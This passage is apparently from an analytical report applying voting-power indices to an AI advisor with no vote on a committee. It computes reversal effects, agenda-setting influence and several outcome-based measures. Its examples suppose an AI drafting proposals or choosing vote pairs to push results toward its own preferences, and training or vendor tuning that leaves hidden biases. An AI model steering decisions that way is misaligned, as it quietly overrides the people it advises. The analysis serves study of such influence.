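Sociologists and game theorists have built more general models in which people influence each other before they vote. The closest to a power index is one that Hoede and Bakker proposed in 1982 and that Rusinowska and de Swart (2007), in *On some properties of the Hoede-Bakker index*, analyse. Each player starts with an inclination towards yes or no. A map B turns the list of inclinations, i, into a list of actual votes, and a decision rule gd turns the votes into +1 if the group decides yes and −1 if it decides no. All lists of inclinations are equally likely. The index of player k is

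HB(k) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ gd(B(i)),

where the sum runs over the lists in which k is inclined towards yes. It equals the proportion of cases in which the group decides as k is inclined, minus the proportion in which it decides the other way.

Rusinowska and de Swart give the example of a family that approves a plan only if both parents vote yes. The father always votes the way the mother is inclined. The child follows the parents when they are inclined the same way, but the family ignores the child's vote. The mother's index is 1, and the father's and the child's are both 0. Judged by the votes alone, the parents seem equally powerful because each has a veto, but Rusinowska and de Swart call the mother a hidden dictator.

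The child in this family joins the discussion but has no vote that counts, so the index can also include an AI advisor. The advisor becomes a fourth player alongside A, B and C, with its recommendation as its inclination, and the decision rule ignores its vote. If A always follows the advisor and the others never do, the advisor has an index of 1/2, A has 0, and B and C keep 1/2 each. If A and B both follow, the advisor has 1 and everyone else 0. If each member follows at rate f, averaging these values over the possible sets of followers gives (3f − f³)/2 again. For a simple majority with fair coins, the reversal effect is therefore a Hoede-Bakker index whose map is random.

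Hoede and Bakker imposed two conditions that limit where their index applies. Reversing every inclination must reverse the decision, and an additional inclination towards yes must never turn a yes decision into a no. A unanimity rule violates the first condition, because a proposal that divides the members fails and would still fail if they all switched sides. A committee that always votes against its advisor violates the second. The formula would give that advisor an index of −1, which is still informative because the size shows total influence and the sign shows that the decision goes against the advisor's inclination.

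The index also assumes that all lists of inclinations are equally likely. *The Hoede-Bakker index modified to the Shapley-Shubik and Holler-Packel indices* removes this assumption and, for a particular distribution of inclinations, obtains the Shapley-Shubik index. Modelling the inclinations that precede the vote therefore involves the same choice between a fair coin and a shared inclination as modelling the votes themselves.

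### Opinion leaders and second opinions

The term opinion leader comes from a study of the 1940 US presidential election. It found that certain people around voters influenced their choices more than the mass media did. Van den Brink, Rusinowska and Steffen (2011), in *Measuring Power and Satisfaction in Societies with Opinion Leaders*, divide a society into leaders, followers and independent actors, who together decide by simple majority. A follower votes against their own inclination only if all of their leaders are inclined the other way. An actor's power score is the number of combinations of the actors' inclinations in which changing that actor's inclination alone would change the result.

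Three independent actors each score 4 out of 8. If actor 2 starts following actor 1, the scores change to 8, 0 and 0, the same as if actor 1 were a dictator. Actor 3 loses all influence even though it follows nobody, because the other two now always form a majority. Actor 1 needs only one follower because it has a vote of its own, while an advisor without a vote would need two.

A second leader weakens the first. If actor 3 also becomes a leader of actor 2, who now follows only when both leaders agree, everyone is back at 4. With five actors the effect is more gradual:

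| Who leads actor 2 | Score of each leader | Score of actor 2 | Score of each independent actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | – | 12 | 12 |
| actor 1 | 24 | 0 | 8 |
| actors 1 and 3 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| actors 1, 3 and 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Suppose the committee consults two AI advisors, and A, B and C always follow them when they agree and toss their own coins when they disagree. If the two recommendations are independent and equally likely to go either way, there are 32 equally likely combinations of recommendations and coin tosses. Each advisor has a reversal effect of 16/32, or 1/2, and each member's own opinion has a power of 8/32, or 1/4. A single advisor whom everyone always followed would have a reversal effect of 1, and each member's opinion would have a power of 0. Two copies of the same AI model would hardly ever disagree, so adding the second copy would restore almost none of the members'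 power.

An AI advisor can also influence members who never see its advice, if they follow members who do. In the model of van den Brink and colleagues, nobody can be both a leader and a follower. *Measuring satisfaction in societies with opinion leaders and mediators* (Molinero, Riquelme and Serna, 2016) adds mediators, who are both. If only A hears the AI and follows it half the time, the reversal effect is 0.25. If B then copies whatever A does, the effect doubles to 0.5.

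### Commands and delegated votes

Hu and Shapley (2003), in *On authority distributions in organizations*, model influence as command. Each member of an organisation has a command game, which specifies the groups whose orders that member must obey on a given issue. These groups depend on the issue because a boss can command an employee at work but not in a presidential election. Orders can pass through several people. A member need not be a person and could, for example, be a computer, which anyone can use if it is in a public library but only its owner can use if it has a password.

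To find out where authority ends up, Hu and Shapley collect the command games in a matrix P. Its entry P(i, j) is j's Shapley-Shubik index in i's command game. The authority distribution π is a solution of

π = πP,

so a player draws authority from everyone over whom it has power, in proportion to how much authority they have themselves. For the committee, one might enter f as the advisor's share of the power over each member's vote and 1 − f as the member's own share. If nobody commands the advisor, the only solution gives it all the authority and the members none, even at f = 0.01. The equation follows commands back to their source however weak they are, so it is the wrong tool for finding out how often advice changes a decision. It is more useful for asking who stands behind the advisor. If an operator has full command of the AI, all the authority moves on to the operator.

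*Authority Measure for Opinion Dynamics* (Milchtaich, Peretz and Tsodikovich, 2024) derives a generalised authority distribution from axioms about how opinions change as people exchange them. This describes advice better than a chain of orders does, but it still measures authority over opinions, and a committee's voting rule applies only afterwards.

Vote delegation matches the following-rate model more closely. In liquid democracy, a voter either votes directly or delegates the vote to another person, who may delegate it further. *Measuring a Priori Voting Power* (Colley, Delemazure and Gilbert, 2023) extends the Penrose-Banzhaf measure to such elections. Each voter delegates with a certain probability, to a delegate chosen at random from those available. A voter who doesn't delegate votes yes or no with equal probability. A voter's power is the probability that the result changes when that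 voter switches from a direct no to a direct yes, taking along every vote delegated to them. If nobody delegates, this is the ordinary Penrose-Banzhaf measure.

The advisor is a delegate with no vote of its own. The weighted games of Colley and colleagues don't cover this case because they give every player a positive weight, but their general definition of a voting rule would allow a rule that ignores the advisor's own vote. If A, B and C each delegate to the advisor with probability f, their formula gives the advisor a power of (3f − f³)/2, the same as before. It gives A a power of (1 − f²)/2, which is the power of A's vote. At f = 0.5 this is 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the power of A's own opinion. The delegation measure is higher because it includes what A could do by taking the vote back.

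Computing the measure exactly is hard in a large network of possible delegations, but one can estimate it by sampling delegations at random and counting how often the result changes. The same method works for a committee whose members follow the AI's advice at different rates or listen to each other as well as to the AI.

### Drafting the options

So far the advisor could only influence how members vote on a given proposal. An advisor that also writes the proposals can influence the result through what it proposes, even if no member follows its advice. AI systems already do some of this work. For example, an agent at Lloyds Banking Group reportedly helps plan the board's agenda.

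*The Power of a Spatially Inferior Player* (Widgrén and Napel, 2002) models a fixed agenda setter who is not one of the voters, and gives the European Commission as an example of an agenda-setting body. The agenda setter proposes a single point on a scale as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Each member votes for the proposal if it is at least as close to what they want as the status quo is.

Suppose a committee of three has no budget for a project yet. A wants to spend 2 million, B 3 million and C 8 million, while the advisor writes its draft to bring the budget as close to 10 million as possible. If the members could propose amounts themselves, B's 3 million would beat any other amount. But if they can only accept or reject the advisor's draft, B will accept anything up to 6 million, because 6 is no further from 3 than zero is. C also prefers 6 million to nothing, so a draft of 6 million passes.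 The advisor has doubled the budget from 3 million to 6 million, although every member voted according to their own opinion.

B's preference still limits the advisor. A draft of 7 million would fail. If B wanted no project, A would become the pivotal member, and nothing above 4 million would pass. In general, the drafter gets the amount it wants only if the pivotal member wants at least half as much. Widgrén and Napel assume that the drafter knows what the members want. An AI advisor that has to guess would need to propose less than it expects could pass, or risk ending up with nothing.

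When the options are not points on a scale, the drafter may have even more freedom. Let the members rank three plans as follows:

- A prefers a to b and b to c;
- B prefers b to c and c to a;
- C prefers c to a and a to b.

By two votes to one, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. This majority cycle means that whoever chooses which two plans the committee votes on can make any of the three win. The advisor can pair a with b to get a, b with c to get b, or c with a to get c. It can do this even if its following rate is zero.

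Only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, so the example is rare. In the other 204, one plan beats both of the others. The advisor can still leave that plan out of the vote, and the runner-up then wins, so the advisor can always choose between at least two results. If the members' and the advisor's rankings are all random, the advisor can get its favourite plan 69 per cent of the time by choosing the pair, compared with 33 per cent if the committee picks the majority's favourite without the advisor.

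One remedy is to let members add the missing option. A plan that beats both of the others will then win in any order of pairwise votes, provided members vote sincerely. The remedy fails if the plans form a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. If members vote on a and b first, for example, a wins and then loses to c. The plan that enters last always wins, so whoever chooses the order of the votes still decides the result, even if they can't choose the options.

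Therefore, even if a committee rarely follows an AI advisor's recommendations, that doesn't prove the advisor has little influence. A board that rejects half of its advisor's recommendations may still choose only among plans that the advisor wrote.

### Whether this influence is power

One can accept all these calculations and still object, on several grounds, that the result is not power. One objection is that A, B and C can start ignoring the advisor tomorrow, whereas nobody can take away B's vote between two meetings, so the advisor has power only as long as the members choose to listen. Hu and Shapley's theory supports this objection. They call an organisation democratic if every member has a veto in his or her own command game, and on that definition nobody commands the votes of A, B and C.

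Members can take back the power they lend the advisor, but this is harder than it sounds. If all three members always follow the advisor and A stops, B and C still carry every recommendation, and the reversal effect stays at 1. At f = 0.5 it falls from 0.69 to 0.5. A needs at least one colleague to stop as well before the advisor loses its majority, and has little reason to study the papers alone if doing so rarely changes anything. Firms have similar arrangements between people. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) models a boss who cannot hand over the formal right to decide, but can give a subordinate informal authority when the two deal with each other repeatedly. It seems odd to say that such a subordinate has no power. The following-rate model can't be used to predict how long members will keep lending the advisor power, because it treats f as fixed.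 Members might follow sensible advice half the time and drop the advisor after one absurd recommendation.

A more difficult objection is that an advisor may change a decision by giving good reasons, which is not obviously a form of power. Pollock points out in *Measuring Power Inequality (vs e.g. Wealth or Income Inequality)* that if power means having people follow one's ideas, some people may have more of it simply because they have better things to say. If a board uses a calculator to find an error in its budget, the calculator changes the decision, but few would call it powerful.

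Part of the answer is that the reversal effect compares opposite recommendations. Members who respond only to good reasons would not have followed the opposite recommendation, since the reasons for it would have been worse. Suppose A, B and C follow the advisor half the time when the evidence is on its side and never when it isn't. A proposal that deserves to pass then passes with probability 0.84 if the advisor recommends it and 0.5 if the advisor opposes it, so the reversal effect is 0.34 instead of 0.69. The remaining 0.34 is still influence, because the advisor determines whether the members hear the good argument at all. The difference between 0.69 and 0.34 measures how uncritical the members are. Calculating it requires two following rates, one for sound advice and one for unsound.

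How much influence an advisor has and whether that influence is good for the committee are separate questions. If each member, judging alone, is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 65 per cent of the time. With f = 0.5 and an advisor that is right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right 83 per cent of the time. With an advisor that is right only half the time, the majority is right 56 per cent of the time. The reversal effect is 0.68 in both cases. Anyone who wants to reserve the word "power" for influence that bypasses judgement must know why members follow the advisor, which can't be determined from the votes.

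The remaining objection is that an AI may not want anything. Van den Brink and colleagues adopt the political theorist Peter Morriss's definition of abilities as "things that we can do when we want". On this definition, a system without aims has no power, however many votes it changes. Treating the AI's recommendation as its inclination makes the calculation possible but doesn't show that the AI wants anything.

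An AI advisor's influence exists whoever it belongs to, and it may belong to the people who determine what the system recommends. Hu and Shapley give an example with three players, in which player 1 commands player 2 and either of them can command player 3. Players 1 and 2 have the same direct power over player 3, but if their orders conflict, player 1 prevails by giving player 2 new orders. Hu and Shapley conclude that player 2's power comes from player 1. An AI advisor that does whatever its operator instructs is in player 2's position.

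One can measure the operator's share by reversing the operator's instruction instead of the advisor's recommendation. If the instruction determines the recommendation with probability g, and the recommendation is otherwise unrelated to it, the operator's reversal effect is g · R. With g = 0.9 and f = 0.5, the operator's effect is 0.62 and the advisor's is 0.69. The same test works for the developer, who can change the system's training, and for a staff member who chooses which documents it reads. These effects need not add up to R, because several people may each be able to change the same recommendation.

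Sometimes nobody chose the tendency that changes the votes. For example, training may have left the system with a preference for acquisitions that neither the developer nor the operator intended or noticed. They could correct it if they knew, so they have the ability to change the results but aren't using it. Whether the system itself has power depends on whether such a tendency counts as an aim, which no voting model can settle. The calculation does show whose instructions to test and how many decisions are at stake. A board's operator can affect only that board, while the developer of a system that advises many boards, like the Emirati one, could affect all of them with a single change.

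## Choosing a measure based on outcomes

The reversal effect is one of several measures that start from a committee's decisions instead of its votes. Political scientists developed some of the others for the European Union, where the European Commission drafts laws but has no vote in the Council of Ministers. *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index* (Schmidtchen and Steunenberg, 2011) describes a procedure in which the Commission makes a proposal that every member of a five-member Council must accept. The formal indices give each of the six players a sixth of the power because each can block a law, although only the Commission can choose what the law says.

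The outcome-based measures agree with the Penrose-Banzhaf measure when independent members cast yes-or-no votes. They can differ widely from it when an advisor drafts the proposals or shares the members' opinions.

### Closeness: the strategic power index

Bernard Steunenberg, Dieter Schmidtchen and Christian Koboldt proposed the strategic power index in 1999. They represent possible decisions as points in a space, such as amounts of money along a line, and give every player an ideal point, the decision that player prefers. The players act strategically, so the rules, ideal points and status quo together determine the outcome.

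Let dᵢ be the distance between player i's ideal point and the outcome, averaged over all combinations of ideal points and status quos. Let d₀ be the average distance for a dummy, here an imaginary observer whose ideal point varies over the same range but who has no say. The index is

Ψᵢ = (d₀ − dᵢ)/d₀.

It equals 1 for a player who always gets exactly what they want and 0 for one who does no better than the observer.

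In a yes-or-no vote, the distance is 0 for a player who gets the result they prefer and 1 for a player who doesn't. Member A in the committee of three loses a quarter of the time and the observer loses half the time, so A's index is (1/2 − 1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2, the same as A's Penrose-Banzhaf measure. An advisor whom each member follows half the time gets the result it recommends 84 per cent of the time. Its index is 0.69, the same as its reversal effect.

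These figures are correct because the advisor's recommendations are unrelated to the members' opinions. The advisor whose correct recommendations stay in sealed envelopes has an average distance of 0 and therefore an index of 1. For this reason, *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (Napel and Widgrén, 2003) argues that the index measures average success, not power. In the paper's example, a group of boys votes on afternoon activities proposed by their leader. The leader's little brother comes along but has no vote. His tastes resemble the leader's, so the chosen activity suits him better on average than it suits the boys who voted, and his index is higher than theirs.

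Schmidtchen and Steunenberg discuss another example from the same critics, in which three players choose among −1, 0 and 1 by majority. The status quo is 0, player 1 always wants 0, and the other two are equally likely to want any of the three. The status quo stays in place unless players 2 and 3 both want −1 or both want 1, which happens in two cases out of nine. The outcomes are the same if player 1 has no vote. The average distance between ideal point and outcome is 2/9 for player 1, 4/9 for each of the other two, and 20/27 for an observer with a random ideal point. The index is therefore 0.7 for player 1, even without a vote, and 0.4 for each of the two voters.

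Schmidtchen and Steunenberg reply that such examples assume knowledge of preferences that an a priori measure should ignore. If the status quo and player 1's ideal point could also take any of the three values, there would be 81 cases instead of nine, and player 1's luck would average out. They concede that luck averages out only under particular assumptions, but they think the right assumption for judging rules is that ideal points are independent and evenly spread. They add that success may matter more than decisiveness in a committee that can only accept or reject proposals from outside.

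The reply is reasonable for someone designing a constitution, but it rules out using the index for most real advisors, because any opinions they share with the board would count as power. In 2002, Steunenberg and Schmidtchen suggested partly fixing this by comparing each player with a separate reference player who has no say. If the little brother's reference player has the same tastes as he does, both are equally close to the outcome, so his score falls to zero.

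Even with independent preferences, the sign of the index can mislead. Like the Hoede-Bakker index, it is −1 for an advisor whom the members always contradict. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg think that negative power makes no sense and that their index becomes negative only when someone mistakes luck for power, but luck can't explain this case.

### Why the index is a modified Penrose-Banzhaf measure

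Felsenthal and Machover proved a general result that explains the match for member A. They assume that members' ideal points are independent and evenly spread over a perfectly symmetric space, such as the corners of a regular polygon, and that the proposal and the status quo are random points in that space. Each member votes for whichever of the two is closer to their ideal point.

Let k be the average distance from a member's ideal point to the closer option and h the average distance to the other one. By the formula for success under fair coins, member i gets the closer option with probability (1 + βᵢ)/2. The average distance is therefore

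dᵢ = k(1 + βᵢ)/2 + h(1 − βᵢ)/2.

For the dummy, β is 0 and the distance is d₀ = (h + k)/2. Subtracting gives d₀ − dᵢ = βᵢ(h − k)/2, and dividing by d₀ gives

Ψᵢ = βᵢ · (h − k)/(h + k).

The fraction depends only on the shape of the space. With two possible decisions, k is 0 and the two measures are identical. With three plans at equal distances of 1 from each other, the member's favourite is one of the two options on the table two times out of three. That makes h = 1 and k = 1/3, so the fraction is 1/2 and A's index drops to 1/4. Even a dictator would score only 1/2, because the favourite plan is sometimes not on the table.

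Felsenthal and Machover regard the result as support for both measures. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg also welcome it, but object that the proof draws proposals at random, while in their model a player chooses them strategically. They illustrate the difference with a game that has the same winning coalitions as the committee of X, Y and Z, where Z needs either X or Y to pass anything. When Z can make one of them a take-it-or-leave-it offer and then turn to the other if it fails, neither can win concessions by refusing. The strategic power index is then 1 for Z and 0 for X and Y, although X and Y each have a Penrose-Banzhaf measure of 1/4.

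### Sensitivity: moving an ideal point slightly

Napel and Widgrén measure how much the outcome moves when one player changes and everything else stays the same. They call the alternative result the shadow outcome. If x is the outcome and λᵢ is player i's ideal point, power in a particular situation is

Dᵢ = ∂x/∂λᵢ,

the rate at which the outcome moves with the ideal point. Averaging Dᵢ over the possible situations gives the player's power before anyone knows what the players want.

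In the budget example, where A wants 2 million, B 3 million and C 8 million, B's amount wins if the members can make their own proposals. If B wanted 3.1 million instead, the budget would rise to 3.1 million, so B's sensitivity is 1. A and C have a sensitivity of 0 because small changes in what they want don't change the budget.

When the advisor drafts a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, it gets 6 million, twice what B wants. B's sensitivity is now 2. The advisor wants 10 million, but its sensitivity is 0 because it would also draft 6 million if it wanted 9 or 11 million. If it wanted 5 million, it would get 5 million, so its sensitivity would be 1 and B's would be 0.

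The average over many such situations is more informative. Napel and Widgrén calculate it for a drafter who has no vote and needs the approval of four of five voters. In their example, the status quo is 0 and all ideal points are random numbers between 0 and 1. The drafter's average sensitivity is 0.625, and each voter's is 0.15.

The same calculation works for three members and simple majority. The drafter gets what it wants unless the middle member's ideal point is less than half the drafter's. The probability that the middle one of three random numbers lies below y is 3y² − 2y³. With y equal to half the drafter's ideal point, this averages to 3/16, so the drafter's sensitivity is 13/16, or 0.81. In the remaining 3/16 of cases, the outcome moves twice as far as the middle member's ideal point. Each member has a one-third chance of being in the middle, so each has a sensitivity of 2 · 3/16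 · 1/3 = 1/8. An AI advisor that drafts the budget would be six and a half times as powerful as a voting member.

A yes-or-no decision cannot change by a small amount, so one compares the results of a yes and a no. The reversal effect is the average difference between the results when an advisor recommends yes and when it recommends no.

Napel and Widgrén also distinguish between changing a player's action and changing the player's preferences. Only a change in preferences lets the other players adjust. For an AI system, tampering with a single recommendation would change its action. Retraining the system to favour larger budgets would be more like changing its preferences if the members know about it, because they can then trust it less. The two changes can have quite different effects on the same committee.

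### Substitution: exchanging one player's preferences for another's

The advisor that doubled the budget but had a sensitivity of 0 shows the weakness of looking at small changes. *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games* (Görlach and Motz, 2024) illustrates this weakness with two players who must agree on a point on a line. Player 1's ideal point is 1, player 2's is 2, and the status quo is 2.5. Player 1 makes one offer, and player 2 accepts any point no farther from 2 than the status quo. Player 1 therefore offers 1.5, the lowest point player 2 will accept. Player 1 would make the same offer if its ideal point were slightly different, so its sensitivity is 0.

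Görlach and Motz instead give player 1 the preferences of player 2. Player 1 would then offer 2, which is worse by 0.5 according to player 1's real preferences. If player 1 could dictate the outcome, the same change in preferences would move it from 1 to 2, which is worse by 1. Player 1's power is the ratio of these two losses, 0.5. The calculation for player 2 also gives 0.5, because player 2 would accept an offer of 1 if it had player 1's preferences.

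In general, the measure is

ρᵢ = average over u′ of [vᵢ(u) − vᵢ(u, with i's preferences replaced by u′)] / [vᵢ(everyone has i's preferences) − vᵢ(everyone has u′)].

Here u is the list of the players' real preferences, and u′ takes each of the different preferences that the other players have. The value of an outcome to player i, vᵢ, always depends on i's real preferences. The denominator is the loss that the exchange would cause if i were a local dictator. A local dictator is a player who, given the others' real preferences, always gets the same result as if everyone shared that player's preferences.

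Görlach and Motz derive the formula from five axioms:

- Invariance under irrelevant extensions: considering additional preferences that no player has doesn't change anyone's power.
- Null players: a player whose preferences never affect the outcome has a power of 0.
- Local dictators: a local dictator has a power of 1.
- Compound games: if an open lottery decides which of several games the players play, their power is the average of their power in those games, weighted by the probabilities. The games must give the same payoffs whenever all players agree.
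- Proportionality: if a small change in a player's preferences has the same effect in one game as a larger change has in another, the player has proportionally more power in the first game.

They prove that no other function satisfies all five in games where the players' interests conflict and players with different preferences would agree on different results.

Because of the null player axiom, this measure differs from the usual measure of bargaining power, which is a player's share of the gains. Suppose two players are dividing a cake. With probability 0.9, player 1 gets all of it and the game ends. Otherwise player 2 proposes a division, and both get nothing if player 1 refuses. Player 2 proposes to keep everything, and player 1 accepts. Player 1's expected share is 0.9. But the division would be the same if player 1 wanted player 2 to have the cake, so player 1's power is 0 by this measure.

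The formula gives player 2 a power of 1, although player 2 decides only one time in ten, because it measures a player's influence relative to what all the players together can control, and the lottery decides the other nine cases. An AI advisor that determined the only decision a board could still influence would also have a power of 1, even if regulators had already settled everything else. The power figure therefore needs to be reported with the share of decisions that the players can influence.

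For a yes-or-no vote, an advisor's power under this measure depends on the members' opinions. Suppose each of three members follows the advisor half the time. If two members favour a proposal and one opposes it, the proposal always passes when the advisor recommends it and passes one time in four when the advisor opposes it. The difference, 0.75, is the advisor's power. When all three members agree and the advisor disagrees, its power is only 0.5. Averaging over opinions set by fair coin tosses, with a convention for cases in which everybody agrees, gives the familiar 0.69.

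Görlach and Motz also calculate the power of a drafter who has no vote in a legislature. Each legislator has one vote, and the ideal points and the status quo are random. With three and nine legislators, the averages are:

| What the drafter can do | Drafter, 3 legislators | Each of the 3 | Drafter, 9 legislators | Each of the 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| must present a draft that others can amend | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.15 |
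| can withhold a draft, but others can amend it | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| can make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.04 |

The drafter's power thus depends far more on whether members can amend proposals than on the size of the committee. A board can limit an AI advisor's influence over its proposals by letting members amend them, provided the advisor cannot keep an issue off the agenda.

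### The set of reachable outcomes

Basteck and Lojkine consider all the outcomes an agent can reach, so they don't have to choose a particular change of preferences. When there are finitely many outcomes, one can count those the agent can reach. In a yes-or-no vote, the count is 2 for a pivotal member and 1 for everyone else, so the average count is 1 plus the probability of being pivotal. For A, the average is 1.5.

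Basteck and Lojkine also prove that if everyone's preferences are random and independent, the average number of outcomes on an agent's menu equals the total number of outcomes times the probability that the agent gets its favourite. For A, this is 2 · 0.75 = 1.5 again. For the advisor whom members follow half the time, it's 2 · 0.84, or about 1.69. This equality also shows why the strategic power index works when preferences are independent.

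Measures based on outcomes can separate an agent's freedom, meaning its influence on what matters to itself, from its power over others. Suppose three people choose offices in order, and the second and third rank the offices in the same way. The first person's choice can lead to three combinations of offices for the other two, but only two different offices for the second person. An AI advisor that assigned the offices would have no freedom in this sense, because it needs no office, but it would have power over all three people. A vote has a single result that matters to every member, so each member's freedom and power over others are the same.

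Counting the outcomes an advisor can reach doesn't reflect how much they differ in importance. An advisor that can choose between budgets of 5.9 million and 6 million gets the same count, two, as one that can choose between nothing and 10 million. If the outcomes are amounts on a scale, one can measure the length of the reachable range instead, but many decisions have no natural scale.

The method also works only for procedures in which nobody gains by misrepresenting their preferences. A yes-or-no majority vote meets this condition, because members can't do better than to vote for what they want. The budget procedure with the advisor's draft does not meet it. If B could make the advisor believe that B wanted only 2 million, the advisor would draft 4 million instead of 6 million, and 4 million is closer to the 3 million B really wants.

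### One budget, four rankings

We can still calculate the reachable range for the drafted budget, as long as we interpret the range as the outcomes that would follow if a player's preferences really changed. Comparing the measures on this one decision shows how differently they rate the same players. Amounts are in millions, and the budget that passes is 6.

| Player | Wants | Distance from the result | Sensitivity | Substitution | Reachable budgets |
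|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 to 6 |
| A | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 6 to 10 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 2 | −0.21 | 4 to 10 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.11 | 4 to 6 |

C is closest to the result, but this is mostly luck. B has the greatest sensitivity, A has the most power by substitution, and the advisor and B have the widest ranges. A scores well because its low ideal point keeps B in the middle. If A wanted as much as C does, C's amount would become the middle one and the advisor could get its full 10 million.

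B's value is negative, even though B's vote settles the matter, because B would be better off with A's preferences, since the advisor would then draft only 4 million. Görlach and Motz find the same effect in a negotiation among three players, where player 3's firmness leads player 2 to make a deal with player 1 that is worse for player 3. They give player 3 a power of −0.25. A negative value therefore means that a player's preferences affect the outcome to that player's disadvantage.

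Basteck and Lojkine criticise the substitution measure for considering only preferences that other players happen to have. In the budget example, if C wanted 3 million instead of 8 million, the budget would still be 6 million and the advisor could still get anything from 0 to 6 million. But the measure would average over two alternatives instead of three, so the advisor's measured power would rise from 0.31 to 0.46. The reachable range is more useful here because it depends only on what the advisor could get the committee to accept.

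### Whether a measure of power may use preferences

All these measures require information about what players want, or at least how they respond, to predict an outcome. Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler argued in 2005 that this disqualifies such measures. In their view, power is a general ability to affect outcomes, a disposition like solubility. Salt is soluble even if nobody puts it in water, and a player who could change a result has power even if they don't want to change it. The main reason, which Schmidtchen and Steunenberg quote, is that "being disinclined to do something does not imply the inability to do it". Braham and Holler conclude that a player's power lies only in the strategies that the rules make available.

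Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, agree that power concerns outcomes and not the satisfaction people get from them. But what someone can bring about depends on how others respond, which depends on what those others want. On a first date, for example, whether a man can continue the evening over another glass of wine depends on whether the woman wants to. It also depends on what she thinks he wants, so even his own preferences can affect his options through her expectations.

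Napel and Widgrén also doubt that one can separate preferences from other constraints. Braham and Holler would not count the lift as an option for someone with a phobia of lifts, but would count it for someone who takes the stairs for exercise. Since a strong aversion can shade into a phobia, there is no obvious place to draw the line. Napel and Widgrén quote David Hume, who felt as safe from an armed enemy afraid of the law as from an enemy in chains.

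The same difficulty arises with AI advice. One board might have a written rule that the AI's recommendation takes effect unless a majority objects. Another might have no such rule, but its members never object because they trust the system. On Braham and Holler's view, the advisor has power only on the first board, although a different recommendation would have changed the decision on both boards.

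The two sides also disagree about how to measure degrees of power. Braham and Holler first ask whether there is any situation in which a player could make a difference, and then use an index to add up such situations. Napel and Widgrén reply that power comes in degrees, just as some salts dissolve more easily than others, and that a measure should give more weight to situations that are more likely to occur. They don't insist that every measure include preferences, since the formal indices may be adequate in a referendum with millions of voters, where there is little room for strategy.

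Schmidtchen and Steunenberg think arguing over the true meaning of power is unproductive and prefer to choose a definition to suit the question at hand. Their example is a vote by three legislators on raising their own pay. Each wants the raise but would rather be seen voting against it. If they vote in turn, the first votes against, leaving the other two to vote in favour. The formal indices give all three the same power, yet each would want to vote first. The example shows that the order matters to the legislators, but it is weaker evidence about influence over the decision, because the raise passes whoever votes first.

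For an advisor without a vote, the dispute is fairly easy to resolve. The calculation has to include the members' readiness to follow the advice, but it can usually leave out the advisor's own preferences. Braham and Holler's rule, as stated, excludes only the preferences of the player whose power is being measured, and one can reverse a recommendation without knowing whether the system wanted anything. The exception is when members react to what they believe the system's aims are. If they suspect that its vendor has tuned it to recommend the vendor's own products, they may follow it less, and the measurement has to include that reaction.

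### The formal indices as averages

The formal and the outcome-based measures are closer than this dispute suggests. Görlach and Motz show that both standard indices are averages of their measure under different assumptions about how often each combination of preferences occurs. In a yes-or-no vote, a member's power by substitution is 1 if the member is pivotal and 0 otherwise, again with a convention for unanimous committees. If s members out of n favour the proposal, the probability of each particular combination is:

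- 1/2ⁿ for the Penrose-Banzhaf measure;
- s!(n − s)!/(n + 1)! for the Shapley-Shubik index.

In the committee of three, A is pivotal in four of the eight combinations, those four being split votes with one or two members in favour. Under the first assumption, each combination has a probability of 1/8, so the average is 1/2. Under the second, it is equally likely that nobody, one member, two members or all three favour the proposal, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/12 and the average is 1/3. In Straffin's interpretation of the index, the members' shared inclination makes these numbers of supporters equally likely.

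Napel and Widgrén derive both indices, up to a scaling factor, in a similar way, by averaging the effect of changing a vote. The formal indices are therefore special cases of the outcome-based measures, in which members vote yes or no, nobody drafts or advises, and opinions follow one of these two distributions. Because the outcome-based measures include these special cases, they meet Felsenthal and Machover's condition for a theory of actual power.

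### Which measure to use for an advisor

If the advisor only recommends yes or no, the reversal effect, which is the yes-or-no form of the sensitivity measure, is the most practical choice. It requires no assumption about what the AI wants, it is zero when nobody reads the advice, and its sign shows whether members follow the advisor or defy it. If the advisor drafts proposals, the reachable range should come first, because the other measures can be zero or depend on who else is on the committee. The substitution measure is useful when a board wants to compare its advisor with its members on a common scale and can say what each of them wants. The strategic power index is best used only for reporting success.

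The last two columns of the table give the values for two advisors. Each of the three members follows the first advisor half the time. The second advisor's recommendations are correct, but the members don't see them until after the vote.

| Measure | Question it answers | What it needs | Followed half the time | Sealed but always correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose-Banzhaf | How often would the player's own vote change the result? | the voting rule | 0 | 0 |
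| Strategic power index | How much closer is the result to what the player wants than to what an outsider wants? | results and ideal points in many situations | 0.69 | 1 |
| Sensitivity (yes-or-no form) | How much would the result change if the player switched sides? | the members' response to each recommendation | 0.69 | 0 |
| Substitution | How much would the result change if the player had another player's preferences, compared with a dictator? | everyone's preferences and the full procedure | 0.69 | 0 |
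| Reachable outcomes | How many results could the player bring about? | the others' preferences and the full procedure | 1.69 on average | 1 |

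## Calculating the advisor's marginal contribution

The reversal effect is one kind of marginal contribution, which is the difference between the result with an agent and the result in a stated comparison situation. To calculate a marginal contribution for an advisor, an analyst has to:

1. name the outcome variable, such as whether the proposal passes, how large the budget is or whether the decision turns out to be right;
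2. name the comparison, such as the same committee without the advisor;
3. compute the difference for each case, counting it as positive if the result moves in the direction the advisor recommended;
4. average the differences over a stated set of cases, such as all the proposals of one year.

Ignoring whether the advisor recommended yes or no can hide its whole effect. When each member of the committee of three follows the advisor half the time (f = 0.5), a yes recommendation raises the probability of approval from 0.50 to 0.84, and a no lowers it from 0.50 to 0.16. These changes of +0.34 and −0.34 average to zero, which would wrongly suggest that the advisor has no influence.

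This advisor's influence also depends on the set of cases. It is greater when the members are divided than when they agree, so on a board that usually agrees before hearing any advice, the advisor has less influence than the overall average of 0.69.

### Choosing the comparison

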